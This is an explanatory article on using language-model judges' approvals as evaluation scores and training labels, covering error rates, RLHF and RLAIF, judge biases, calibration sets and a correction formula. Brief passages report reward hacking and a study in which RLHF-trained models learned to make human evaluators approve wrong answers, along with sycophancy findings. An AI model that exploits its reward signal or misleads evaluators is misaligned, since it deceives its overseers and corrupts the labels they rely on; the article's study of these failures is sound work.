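# Can a judge model's approvals serve as training labels?

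## Judge models, labels and ground truth

A judge model is a language model that assesses another model's outputs. It reads an answer, usually with the question and instructions on what to look for, and returns an approval or rejection, a score, or a preference between two answers. Because human raters are slow and expensive, researchers and AI companies use judges' verdicts to report how good a model is and to train it.

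*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chat assistants. One question gives f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2), which is 32 − 18 − 14 = 0. Suppose a model gets one sign wrong and answers 36, and a judge model reads the tidy working and approves it. A script then counts the answer as correct in a results table and adds the question and answer to a training file for the model to imitate. One wrong entry among several hundred barely changes the results table, but the training file now contains a worked example of a mistake.

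The slip is invented, but judges do make errors of this kind. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten maths questions with pairs of answers from two small models, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct in 14 of the 20 trials. The count fell to 6 when they asked it to reason step by step, and to 3 when they put a reference solution in the prompt. In one example, GPT-4 could solve the problem when they posed it separately, yet it still accepted a wrong answer. GPT-4 is a 2023 model, so these counts are weak evidence about current judges. With any judge, though, using the same approval in the results table and as a training label raises the questions addressed below of when a judge's approval can stand in for the truth, and whether an approval that is good enough for the results table is also good enough for a training label.

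### The terms

The *policy* is the model that answered the question and that training will change. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. For a language model, the prompt is the situation and the response is the action, so the model is the policy. The *judge* is the model that assesses the response, and the *verdict* is its recorded output on one item. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes the verdict as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the item under assessment and C is whatever else the judge receives (criteria, examples, a reference answer). An ordinary judge has only x, C and what it learned in training to go on, so its verdict cannot reflect a decisive fact found elsewhere, such as what happens when someone runs the code.

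A *gold label* comes from a check that is independent of the judge and serves as the standard for the task. For f(2) the check is arithmetic. For a computer program it may be a set of tests, and for an open question it is usually a careful person's assessment. "Ground truth" is the informal name for what gold labels record, though it slightly overstates their reliability. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026), two people marked the same model answers to trivia questions. Their agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On deliberately ambiguous questions it fell to 0.75.

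A *proxy label* is any label that stands in for a gold label, with an error rate that may or may not be known. A judge's verdict is a proxy label even when the judge has a *reference answer*, a known correct answer to compare the output with, because the judge can still be wrong about whether the two match. If the reference is "0", a string comparison would reject "the value is zero". A judge would probably accept it, but might also accept an answer that doesn't match.

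### Three forms of verdict

The simplest verdict is to approve or reject. The judge reads "f(2) = 36" and returns "incorrect".

A score rates the output on a scale. For another MT-Bench prompt, which asks for a travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii, a judge might return 7 out of 10. A cutoff turns scores into approvals, but the choice of cutoff can change how well the judge performs. Ilia and Aziz compared automatic judges including ROUGE-L, a formula that measures how much of a reference text reappears in an answer. On one set of trivia answers, ROUGE-L ranked among the good judges with a cutoff of 0.1 but was mediocre with a cutoff of 0.3.

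A pairwise preference marks one of two outputs as better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a dataset of human preferences, in which two models are asked who the South African president is. One answers "Jacob Zuma". The other answers Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change, and this second answer is preferred. It is also the more accurate answer, but the format doesn't guarantee that, since one answer would be preferred even if both were wrong.

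Each form has practical drawbacks. Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of models (20 models make 190 pairs), and that single scores can miss small differences and may shift when someone replaces the judge model.

### How a model learns after pretraining

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, over a very large body of text. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers then apply further training, called post-training. It has three main methods, and a judge model can take a person's place in each.

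The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer assembles prompts with good responses and trains the model to reproduce the responses token by token. The recipe behind OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), which became the template for the field, used about 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. Later recipes rely on responses written by models. The open Tülu 3 recipe from the Allen Institute for AI used around a million. Developers use a judge to separate the good responses from the bad. A model generates several candidates for each prompt, the judge approves some of them, and the approved ones become the training file. The wrong answer of 36 entered its training file this way.

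Learning from human preferences, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is based on the observation that people find it easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. It has two steps.

1. People compare pairs of responses, and the developer fits a *reward model* to their choices. The reward model assigns every response y to a prompt x a number r(x, y). The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of preferring response A to response B is σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gaps matter. Adding 5 to every reward would change nothing.
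2. The policy generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity it maximises is the average reward minus a penalty, E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref). The KL term measures how far the policy π has drifted from the model π_ref it started from, and β sets how much drift costs. Without some such restraint the policy can raise its reward by exploiting the reward model's errors, which is called reward hacking.

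A judge can make the comparisons in step 1. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, this replaces the probability that a human prefers A with the probability that an AI model does, and the reward model then learns the judge's preferences. A judge can also replace the reward model in step 2 and score each response as the policy produces it. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a system of the second kind, where the judge reasons before giving a reward, with or without a reference answer. Both arrangements are forms of *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF).

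The third method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program compares the final number with the reference answer, or runs the code against tests, and returns a reward of 1 or 0. Tülu 3 introduced the name and used the method on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek then made it central to a much larger training run for R1. Nobody labels individual responses in this method, so a judge has no labeller to replace. Most questions have no program that can check the answer, however, and a judge can extend the method to them. Liu and colleagues cite work that used GPT-4o to give a yes-or-no reward for whether medical answers were correct. Lambert describes *rubrics*, lists of criteria for a single prompt, which a judge can check one at a time. For example, the rubric for a request for five obscure museum artefacts requires the response to contain exactly five, and also includes softer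 criteria such as clarity.

In all these cases, the training code receives the reward as a number, so a 1 from a test suite is indistinguishable from a 1 from a judge, although the first may count as a gold label and the second is a proxy.

### Verdict against truth

To find out how good the proxy is, one needs a set of outputs that carry both a gold label and a verdict. Suppose a policy produces 200 outputs, of which 120 are correct by the gold standard, and a judge approves or rejects each one. The counts here are invented:

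| | Correct by gold label | Wrong by gold label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge approves | 108 | 24 | 132 |
| Judge rejects | 12 | 56 | 68 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of correct outputs that the judge approves (108 of 120, or 90%). *Specificity* is the share of wrong outputs that it rejects (56 of 80, or 70%). The *false-approval rate*, which is 1 minus the specificity, is the share of wrong outputs that it approves (24 of 80, or 30%). It is easy to confuse with the share of approvals that are wrong (24 of 132, or 18%).

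The *pass rate*, the share of all outputs that the judge approves, is 66%. The *true accuracy* is 60%. A results table built on this judge would overstate the policy's accuracy by six percentage points, a modest error, because the 12 wrongful rejections cancel half of the 24 wrongful approvals. The errors don't cancel in a training file made of the approved outputs, which contains 24 wrong answers out of 132 and lacks the 12 correct answers that the judge rejected.

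Whether a judge errs by approving wrong answers or by rejecting correct ones matters for evaluation too. Ilia and Aziz studied confidence measures, which should give correct answers high scores. They ranked seven measures by how well each separated correct answers from wrong ones, first using human labels and then using labels from various automatic judges. When a small Llama model answered ambiguous questions, the measure that was best by human labels had an average rank of 1.4 under the good judges but 6.4, close to last, under the bad ones. The worst judges tended to be crude text-matching rules, and language models did better. But a judge's overall quality only roughly predicted how much its labels distorted the ranking, and Ilia and Aziz attribute part of the remaining variation to how each kind of error correlated with the confidence scores.

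Pairwise verdicts do not fit the table directly, because both answers may be wrong. They are usually measured by how often they agree with human preferences.

### Where the practice came from

The two uses of verdicts have separate origins, a year apart.

Early work on RLHF, from game-playing agents in 2017 to InstructGPT, used human comparisons. In *Constitutional AI*, published by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic in 2022, a model supplied preferences for training by choosing the better of two responses, guided by a list of written principles. Lambert credits that paper with the term RLAIF and calls the method the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data for RLHF.

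Researchers had long scored generated text with formulas such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count words shared with a reference text and are of little use when many different answers would be good. Zheng and colleagues systematically studied using a language model instead, an approach they had described in an earlier blog post and others were trying in parallel. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from roleplay to maths, and the team compared GPT-4's preferences with about 3,000 expert votes and a similar number from the public. GPT-4 agreed with the human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. That result did much to make model judges respectable, but it measures agreement on which answer people prefer, and the same paper also reported the 14 wrong maths answers out of 20.

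### How common it is now

Evaluation by judge has become ordinary very quickly. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from four language-technology conferences. Fewer than 1% used a language model as judge before 2023, and 46% did in 2025. Over the whole period, 2020 to 2025, the share with human evaluation slipped from 51% to 43%. The survey leaves out tasks where a program can check the output, so it describes the open-ended work for which judges are most tempting. (Its own data came from language models reading the papers. On whether a paper used a judge, they matched human annotators about 95% of the time.)

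Researchers have adopted judge models faster than they have checked them. Only 16% of the 2025 papers compared the judge with human ratings, or about a third of those that used a judge, if the 16% is of all that year's papers. Ilia and Aziz found something similar in a narrower field. Of 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation, 91% used an automatic judge of some kind to decide correctness, and 39% used a language model as the judge. Only 23% of the papers with an automatic judge validated it against people. These counts support the earlier argument by Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, that adoption was outpacing scrutiny.

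The evidence on how widely judges are used in training comes more from practitioners' judgement than from counts. Lambert calls RLAIF "a default method" in post-training. Much of the reason is price, since a single human preference costs a dollar or more and one from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. He also thinks that judges are used far more for evaluation than for training, because far more people evaluate models than train them, and that human data has kept a place in the largest pipelines. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) makes a weaker claim, that RLAIF could become a dominant approach for tasks without ground-truth labels. The two claims are probably about different things. Lambert's covers the whole family of methods, including preference data that a judge labels once, before training starts, while the paper's is about a judge that supplies the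 reward throughout training, as the policy changes in response.

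## What a judge's approval does and does not establish

When a judge approves the answer f(2) = 36, the log of the run proves only that this judge, with this prompt, approved this output. The approval is evidence that f(2) equals 36, as a positive test result is evidence of a disease, but whether the answer is correct depends on the arithmetic.

Even as a fact about the judge, an approval applies only to a particular version and prompt. In the maths trials by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 wrongly approved far fewer of the same answers when the prompt included a reference solution. A record that GPT-4 approved an answer therefore means little unless it also gives the judge's version and the prompt's wording.

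### How much an approval is worth

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the running example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Suppose this judge grades 1,000 answers from a weak model, of which 200 are correct, and 1,000 from a strong model, of which 800 are correct.

| | Weak model (200 correct) | Strong model (800 correct) |
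|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved | 180 | 720 |
| Wrong answers approved | 240 | 60 |
| Share of approvals that are right | 43% | 92% |
| Correct answers rejected | 20 | 80 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 560 | 140 |
| Share of rejections that are right | 97% | 64% |

The judge is equally good in both columns, but most of its approvals of the weak model are mistakes, while nearly all its approvals of the strong model are correct. Its rejections are mostly correct for the weak model and mostly mistaken for the strong one.

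An approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by the judge's sensitivity divided by its false-approval rate, here 0.9/0.3 = 3. The starting odds depend on the model being assessed. The weak model's answers start at odds of 1 to 4, and an approval raises them to 3 to 4, which is a 43% chance of being correct. The strong model's answers start at 4 to 1 and rise to 12 to 1, which is 92%.

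So the same judge's approvals are more reliable for some models than for others, and can vary by subject for a single model that is good at algebra and bad at geometry. A developer who wants 90% of approvals to be right can use this judge only on a model that already answers at least 75% of questions correctly. To reach 90% on the weak model, the false-approval rate would have to fall from 30% to 2.5%. Developers most want to train a model on the tasks it does badly, which is where the judge's approvals are least reliable. The judge still helps on the weak model, since 43% of the approved answers are correct, compared with 20% of the unfiltered ones.

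The judge approves 42% of the weak model's answers and 78% of the strong model's, while their true accuracies are 20% and 80%. Someone who knows the judge's error rates can correct these pass rates, but still can't identify which 240 of the weak model's 420 approved answers are wrong and remove them from a training file.

This assumes the judge errs at the same rates on both models. Lee and colleagues make a similar assumption when they apply error rates from one set of answers to another, though they note that length and style may also sway a judge. The assumption may well be wrong here, because a strong model's mistakes are probably harder to spot. If the judge approved 60% of those mistakes instead of 30%, the share of the strong model's approved answers that are correct would drop from 92% to 86%.

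### Answers that can be checked

The arithmetic takes for granted that each answer is either correct or wrong. What makes it so depends on the task.

For f(2) or a computer program, ground truth is a result that anyone can reproduce. APPS, a collection of programming problems, averages 34 tests per problem, and a program counts as correct if it passes them all. Tests can miss bugs, so even this label is slightly weaker than "correct", and it gets weaker with fewer tests. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) shows a program that passed every test its human evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in APPS.

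Judges also agree most on questions of this kind. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark scored by five judge models, reports a kappa of 0.868 between judges on quantitative reasoning and 0.682 on whether a response met more subjective constraints. Agreement doesn't prove the judges right, since they may share a mistake, but where a check exists, a developer can run it on a sample to see whether they are right.

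### Questions that experts settle

No program can decide whether a legal judgment is well reasoned. Ground truth for such a question is what competent people conclude when they have enough time and information and an agreed way to resolve their differences. The more they agree, the firmer that ground truth is.

Human experts sometimes agree closely. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts labelled model outputs, and the kappa between pairs of experts on validity ranged from 0.82 to 0.91. The judge reached 0.82 against their combined label. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), two expert coders classified what became of a model's claim after a user disputed it, and they reached only 0.54. The judge did about as well against a human coder, at 0.52, but when experts agree this little, a single label from either the judge or a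 human is weak evidence of the correct classification.

Judge models can disagree about individual items and still agree on a broader comparison. In *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026), several judge models accepted or rejected machine-written exam questions in three formats. Every judge ranked the formats in the same order, so any one of them could have been used to compare formats. But the judges often disagreed about individual questions, and the paper concludes that this limits what any one judge's pass rate can certify. The contents of a training file built from approved questions would have depended on which judge approved them.

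A more worrying case is a judge that has the experts' own criteria but still gives marks far from theirs. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three language models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public procurement. In the written part, candidates draft a judgment on a case and need 50 out of 100 points to pass. The official examining committee marked the models' scripts. The researchers then gave the same scripts to GPT-4o, along with criteria drawn from the committee's documents and the correct legal analysis.

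| Script written by | Committee's total | GPT-4o's total | Committee on legal provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o on legal provisions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The judge comfortably passed all three scripts, which the committee had failed. The models had misapplied some provisions and cited others that do not exist, yet the judge gave them nearly full marks for their use of the law. Its marks for style and language were much closer to the committee's. It gave each script 8 out of 10, while the committee gave them 7, 7 and 3. The committee members said that the judgments had looked legally sound to them too at first glance, and that they noticed the faults on closer reading.

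A stricter pass mark would not have made GPT-4o a reliable judge. Its scores spanned only 5 points, while the committee's spanned 29. It also ranked Claude's script above GPT-4.1's, which the committee thought best, so no cutoff would have selected the best script alone. The study is small, though, with three scripts and one judge, which is now an old model. Every script deserved to fail, so the study provides evidence of false approvals but doesn't show whether GPT-4o would have recognised a good judgment.

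### Matters of preference and principle

Some questions have no single right answer, even for experts with unlimited time. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls a rating task *indeterminate* when more than one rating is reasonable. For example, people can reasonably disagree about whether a long answer is more helpful than a short one, and whether a remark is toxic can depend on the listener's culture.

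They trace disagreement between raters to three causes: raters may interpret the item differently, make a mistake through inattention, or find two answers reasonable but have to pick one because the form allows only one. The last cause can decide a "gold" label by itself. Suppose that of 100 people, 40 think a comment can only be called toxic, 20 think it can only be called harmless, and 40 think either label is fair. If those last 40 split evenly, the vote is 60 to 40 for toxic. If they all choose harmless, the vote is 60 to 40 for harmless. People hold the same opinions of the comment in both cases, but a judge that answers "toxic" is marked right in the first and wrong in the second.

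Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity. The usual method chooses the judge that agrees most with a single gold label per item, and they found that this judge performed 34% worse than the one their own method chose. They recommend asking raters to select every answer they consider reasonable. Ground truth then becomes a distribution of opinion in a stated group of people, and a judge's approval is evidence about that distribution.

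A judge can assess responses against the documents AI companies publish to describe how their models should behave. One view is that the judge then partly sets the standard it applies. For example, a principle may require the model to be factual but leave open whether a deliberately incomplete answer breaks it. The judge has to choose a reading, and a model trained on its verdicts will learn that reading, much as a court's rulings settle what a vague statute requires. If this view is right, no independent fact determines whether the response meets the standard in such cases, so the judge's approval can't be evidence of one.

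*Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that documents specifying how a model should behave often contain gaps and contradictions, which leave annotators and training algorithms considerable discretion. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models judged 5,000 responses against OpenAI's Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Claude must therefore have flagged at least 630 responses that o3 did not, and filtering training data with Claude would produce a noticeably different model from filtering it with o3. The researchers examined the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations of the principles, and few to oversight or error. However, their scenarios deliberately set one value against another, so ordinary requests would probably produce less disagreement.

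A judge can still apply a principle wrongly. If a rubric asks for exactly five museum artefacts and the judge approves a list of four, the approval is wrong on any reading of the rubric. Some patterns in judges' verdicts also look more like bias than careful reading of the text. In *SpecEval* (2025), which scored models against documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, gemini-2.0-flash was lenient and gpt-4.1 tended to be strict whichever document they applied, and swapping the documents barely changed the scores. Both judges also rated their own outputs slightly higher under their own company's document.

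An experiment at Meta partly supports both views. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that turn values such as supportiveness and empathy into grading criteria. When a small Llama model was trained on criteria that emphasised a value, its rate of agreeing with users it should have corrected or challenged was 2.95 percentage points higher than when the same model was trained on criteria that played the value down. The effect is modest, and the team had picked values likely to produce it; with randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions. The criteria still shaped what the model learned, as the first view predicts, but part of what it learned was wrong, because agreeing with a user's false claim is a mistake even when it is supportive.

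The view is therefore right about cases that a document leaves open, but it does not hold in general. In those open cases, an approval shows that the output fits the judge's reading of the text. A developer can use the approval as a label after examining that reading and deciding to adopt it. Without that check, the developer is training on whichever reading the judge applied.

### Do human labels deserve more trust?

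Human labels need the same scrutiny, since most gold labels outside mathematics and programming come from people.

Human annotators sometimes disagree with each other at least as much as they disagree with a judge. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), two annotators decided whether models had kept or abandoned a position under attack. On the 30 items that both labelled, their kappa was 0.395, and the judge's agreement with them was between 0.405 and 0.469. The paper attributes the disagreement to borderline cases that the labels did not clearly cover.

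People also like to be agreed with. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from a dataset of human preferences that Anthropic had collected for training. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, then fitted a statistical model to find which features predicted the human choice. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors that a response would be chosen, though truthfulness also made it more likely. In a separate test, crowd-workers without internet access compared a truthful correction of a popular misconception with a persuasive answer that endorsed it. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

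Later evidence makes the bias look smaller and more confined to particular settings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one. They used a language model to grade agreeableness, and it had matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of a test set. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Much of the margin came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Human preferences thus depend partly on who answers and what they are asked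 to do.

Training a model can change how often an evaluator approves its wrong answers, even when the evaluator is a person. Wen and colleagues trained models by RLHF and asked people to judge whether the models' answers were correct. On questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, with three minutes per question, evaluators approved 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after it, although the model had barely become more accurate. With a different reward model, the rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. On programming tasks, with ten minutes per task, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The models were small for their time, but the results bear on the arithmetic above because they show that a false-approval rate depends on both the evaluator and the model.

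The same study gives a reason to distrust agreement as a measure of accuracy. On the programming tasks, different evaluators' ratings correlated at 0.63 with one another but at only 0.49 with correctness. The evaluators probably shared some mistakes, such as trusting a program that passed a few simple tests.

However, Wen and colleagues could count these errors only because they had better labels from people to compare with. For the reading questions, three to five people had settled each correct answer with no time limit. The evaluators were also human but had less time, so the difference in reliability comes from the procedure. This is the main reason human labels can still serve as the standard. An organisation can give people more time, better sources and a second opinion, ask them to explain their answers, and overrule them when the explanation is poor. Lee and colleagues use the same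 idea in their method, which treats human evaluation as ground truth on the assumption that people agree or that a protocol fixed in advance resolves their disagreements.

A developer who wants to know what users prefer needs to measure the users' considered preferences, which a judge can only predict.

Models can also be given more time and second opinions, and on some tasks a panel of strong judges is surely more accurate than a tired annotator. Showing this for a particular task requires comparing the panel's labels with labels that don't rest on a model's judgment, such as those from a calculation, a set of tests or a careful group of experts. Until someone makes that comparison, the panel's accuracy is a guess. Afterward, the panel can stand in for the experts on similar items, with the error rate that the comparison found.

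Research papers do not always use "gold" in its ordinary sense. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), for example, trains and evaluates its judges and policies against a single "gold-standard judge", which is another language model. This is reasonable for a controlled experiment because it provides a fixed target and unlimited labels. However, a high score in such an experiment shows only that the reference model rated the policy's answers highly. Determining whether the answers were good requires a gold label in the ordinary sense.

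## Measuring a judge's errors and correcting its scores

The value of an approval depends on the judge's sensitivity and specificity for the outputs it evaluates. A developer can estimate both from a calibration set, a sample of outputs with both gold labels and judge verdicts, and then use the estimates to correct the pass rate.

### Building the calibration set

The sample should be drawn at random from the outputs the judge will assess, because a judge's error rates depend on which model wrote the answers. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on answers from older, weaker models, then tested them on picking the correct answer from pairs written by newer, stronger ones. On olympiad-style maths problems, all nine combinations of judge and training recipe did worse on the newer answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Error rates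 measured on older outputs may therefore understate the judge's errors on new ones. Training a policy against the judge also changes the policy's outputs, so a calibration set can stop being representative during a single run.

People then label the sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. Someone who knows that the judge approved an answer may check it less carefully, which would make the judge seem more accurate than it is. Having two people label each item helps, because their disagreements show how reliable the gold labels are.

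The developer can estimate specificity only from wrong answers, and a random sample contains few of them if the model is usually right. With a model that is 95% accurate, 200 labels yield about ten mistakes. Labeling mostly the outputs the judge rejected would turn up more mistakes, but it would leave out many of those the judge approved, so specificity would look too high unless the developer reweighted the items.

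Next, the judge assesses the sample with the same version, prompt and parsing code as the real run. The parsing code matters because it turns the judge's text into a recorded verdict, and it can make serious errors. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, studied whether small models abandon correct trivia answers when a user objects. Their judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, replied with one of four words: CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR. The first run of their pilot recorded 190 answers as correct, 10 as retracted and none as incorrect or unclear. It also gave a model with only 1.5 billion parameters a perfect score on its initial answers.

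They knew this was impossible, because they had read transcripts in which the model settled on a wrong answer. The parser looked for "CORRECT" first, and "INCORRECT" contains that string, so it had recorded every INCORRECT as CORRECT. They fixed it by matching whole words and testing for INCORRECT first. Because they had saved the transcripts, they only had to repeat the grading. They advise checking the distribution of verdicts for impossible values before trusting any of them. A calibration set would also have exposed the bug, since the measured specificity would have been close to zero.

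The last step is to count the judge's correct decisions. If the judge approves 90 of 100 correct answers and rejects 70 of 100 wrong ones, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 94% for sensitivity and from about 60% to 78% for specificity. The intervals belong in the report with the estimates, because this uncertainty also affects any corrected score.

### Why agreement misleads

Researchers often describe a judge by its agreement with the gold labels, meaning the share of items on which the two match. If a model is right 95% of the time, a judge that approves all of the model's answers agrees with the gold labels on 95% of them, though it never catches a mistake. A much more useful judge, with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, agrees on only 90%.

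Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, avoids this problem. It is 0 for the judge that approves everything and 0.8 for the useful one. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues for evaluating judges by the average of sensitivity and specificity, which equals (J + 1)/2, so it ranks judges in the same order. If a judge's error rates stay fixed, neither number changes with the share of outputs that are correct.

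High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking of models either. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove that a judge with 85% agreement can overstate one model's accuracy by 15 points and understate another's by the same amount. Without further assumptions, its ranking of two models is guaranteed to be correct only if their true accuracies differ by more than 30 points. Leading models are often only a point or two apart, so guaranteeing a correct ranking of them would require agreement above 99%.

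This is a worst case, but Dorner and colleagues also describe a plausible way for rankings to go wrong. Suppose a judge's own answers are used as the key for a set of yes-or-no questions. Two models both get right everything the judge gets right, but one gets more of the remaining questions right than the other. The judge is wrong on those questions, so it marks the extra correct answers as mistakes and gives the better model the lower score. In a more realistic test, they used Llama 3 70B's answers to score ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which Llama 3 was 79% accurate. The order of the models changed substantially.

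### Known biases

Some of a judge's errors follow patterns. A judge that compares two answers may favour one because of its position in the prompt. When Zheng and colleagues showed pairs of similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65% of pairs, and Claude-v1 for 24%. A common remedy is to run both orders and count a preference only if the judge picks the same answer each time.

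Judges may also favour longer answers. The same team padded answers that contained lists by adding rephrased copies of the items, which added no information. Two of their three judges each preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while the third, GPT-4, did so 9% of the time. GPT-4 also gave its own answers a win rate about 10 points higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a rate about 25 points higher, though the team considered the data too thin to establish a bias. All these figures come from 2023 models, but they are a reason to test a current judge for the same faults.

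More recent evidence shows that favouritism towards similar models is hard to isolate. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used Gemma 4 31B to judge answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 12B, which is in the same family, and from Qwen 2.5 7B. J was 0.18 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 on Qwen's. Mistral Large, which belongs to neither family, showed a similar gap, with a J of 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Most of the gap therefore probably reflects how hard Gemma 3's answers were to judge, rather than errors that the two Gemma models share.

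A judge's biases matter most for measurement when they affect one model more than another. If a judge is equally lenient towards every model, the leniency shows up in the measured specificity and the correction below removes it. But if it is lenient towards long answers, it will favour a model that writes at length, and error rates measured on a terser model will not reveal this.

### How example verdicts inflated a benchmark score

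A judge's prompt often includes a few worked examples with verdicts, which can add their own bias. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested a system that answers questions about short videos. One model looks at a few frames and writes an answer. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, compares it with a reference answer and returns "Yes" or "No", whichever it assigns the higher probability. Each prompt had four examples. Three of the four verdicts were Yes in one set of examples, two were Yes in each of two other sets, and only one was Yes in another.

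On the NExT-QA benchmark, the judge approved 82.2% of answers with the Yes-heavy examples and an average of 55.4% with the other three sets. Changing the examples would therefore have raised the reported accuracy by 26.8 points. On a second benchmark, MSVD-QA, the increase was 15.6 points.

The answering model also saw the examples, so better answers could explain some of the gain. To rule this out, the researchers used 200 NExT-QA questions on which the model gave identical answers whichever examples it saw. Two people who could not see the judge's verdicts labelled the answers, and 113 of the 200 (56.5%) counted as correct. The agreement figures below are calculated from the error counts.

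| Yes verdicts among the four examples | Judge's pass rate | Wrong answers approved (of 87) | Correct answers rejected (of 113) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 68.5% |
| 2 | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 59.0% |
| 2 (another set) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 65.5% |
| 3 | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 63.5% |

With the Yes-heavy examples, sensitivity was 94% but specificity was 24%. Agreement was 63.5%, between the figures for the two evenly split sets, so a researcher who monitored only agreement would have noticed nothing unusual.

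Skewing the examples towards No did not lower the pass rate. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tended to approve, so the Yes-heavy examples reinforced this tendency while the No-heavy ones had to overcome it. They could have tested this explanation by recording the judge's probabilities for Yes and No, but they did not.

The result comes from one small judge and one Yes-heavy set, which also had a different mix of question types. Claude Opus 4.7 settled the 30 items on which the two people disagreed, so the gold labels are not purely human. The direction of the effect is believable because the answers did not change and the errors were so one-sided, but another judge might show a much smaller effect or none.

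Ahmad and colleagues recommend two easy remedies, balancing the example verdicts and averaging results over at least four draws of examples. Averaging matters because pass rates with a single example varied by 18 points on NExT-QA, depending on which example they drew. Splitting the example verdicts evenly removed the inflation, but the judge was still wrong on 69 or 82 of the 200 answers.

### The correction formula

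Once a developer knows a judge's error rates, simple algebra gives the accuracy behind a pass rate. Write θ for the true accuracy, q1 for sensitivity and q0 for specificity. A share θ of the outputs is correct, and the judge approves a fraction q1 of those. The remaining 1 − θ are wrong, and it approves a fraction 1 − q0 of those. The expected pass rate p is the sum:

p = q1·θ + (1 − q0)(1 − θ) = (q1 + q0 − 1)·θ + (1 − q0)

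Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

For a pass rate of 0.42, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the formula gives (0.42 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.12/0.6 = 0.20, which is the weak model's true accuracy in the earlier example of 1,000 answers. Lee and colleagues take the formula from Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

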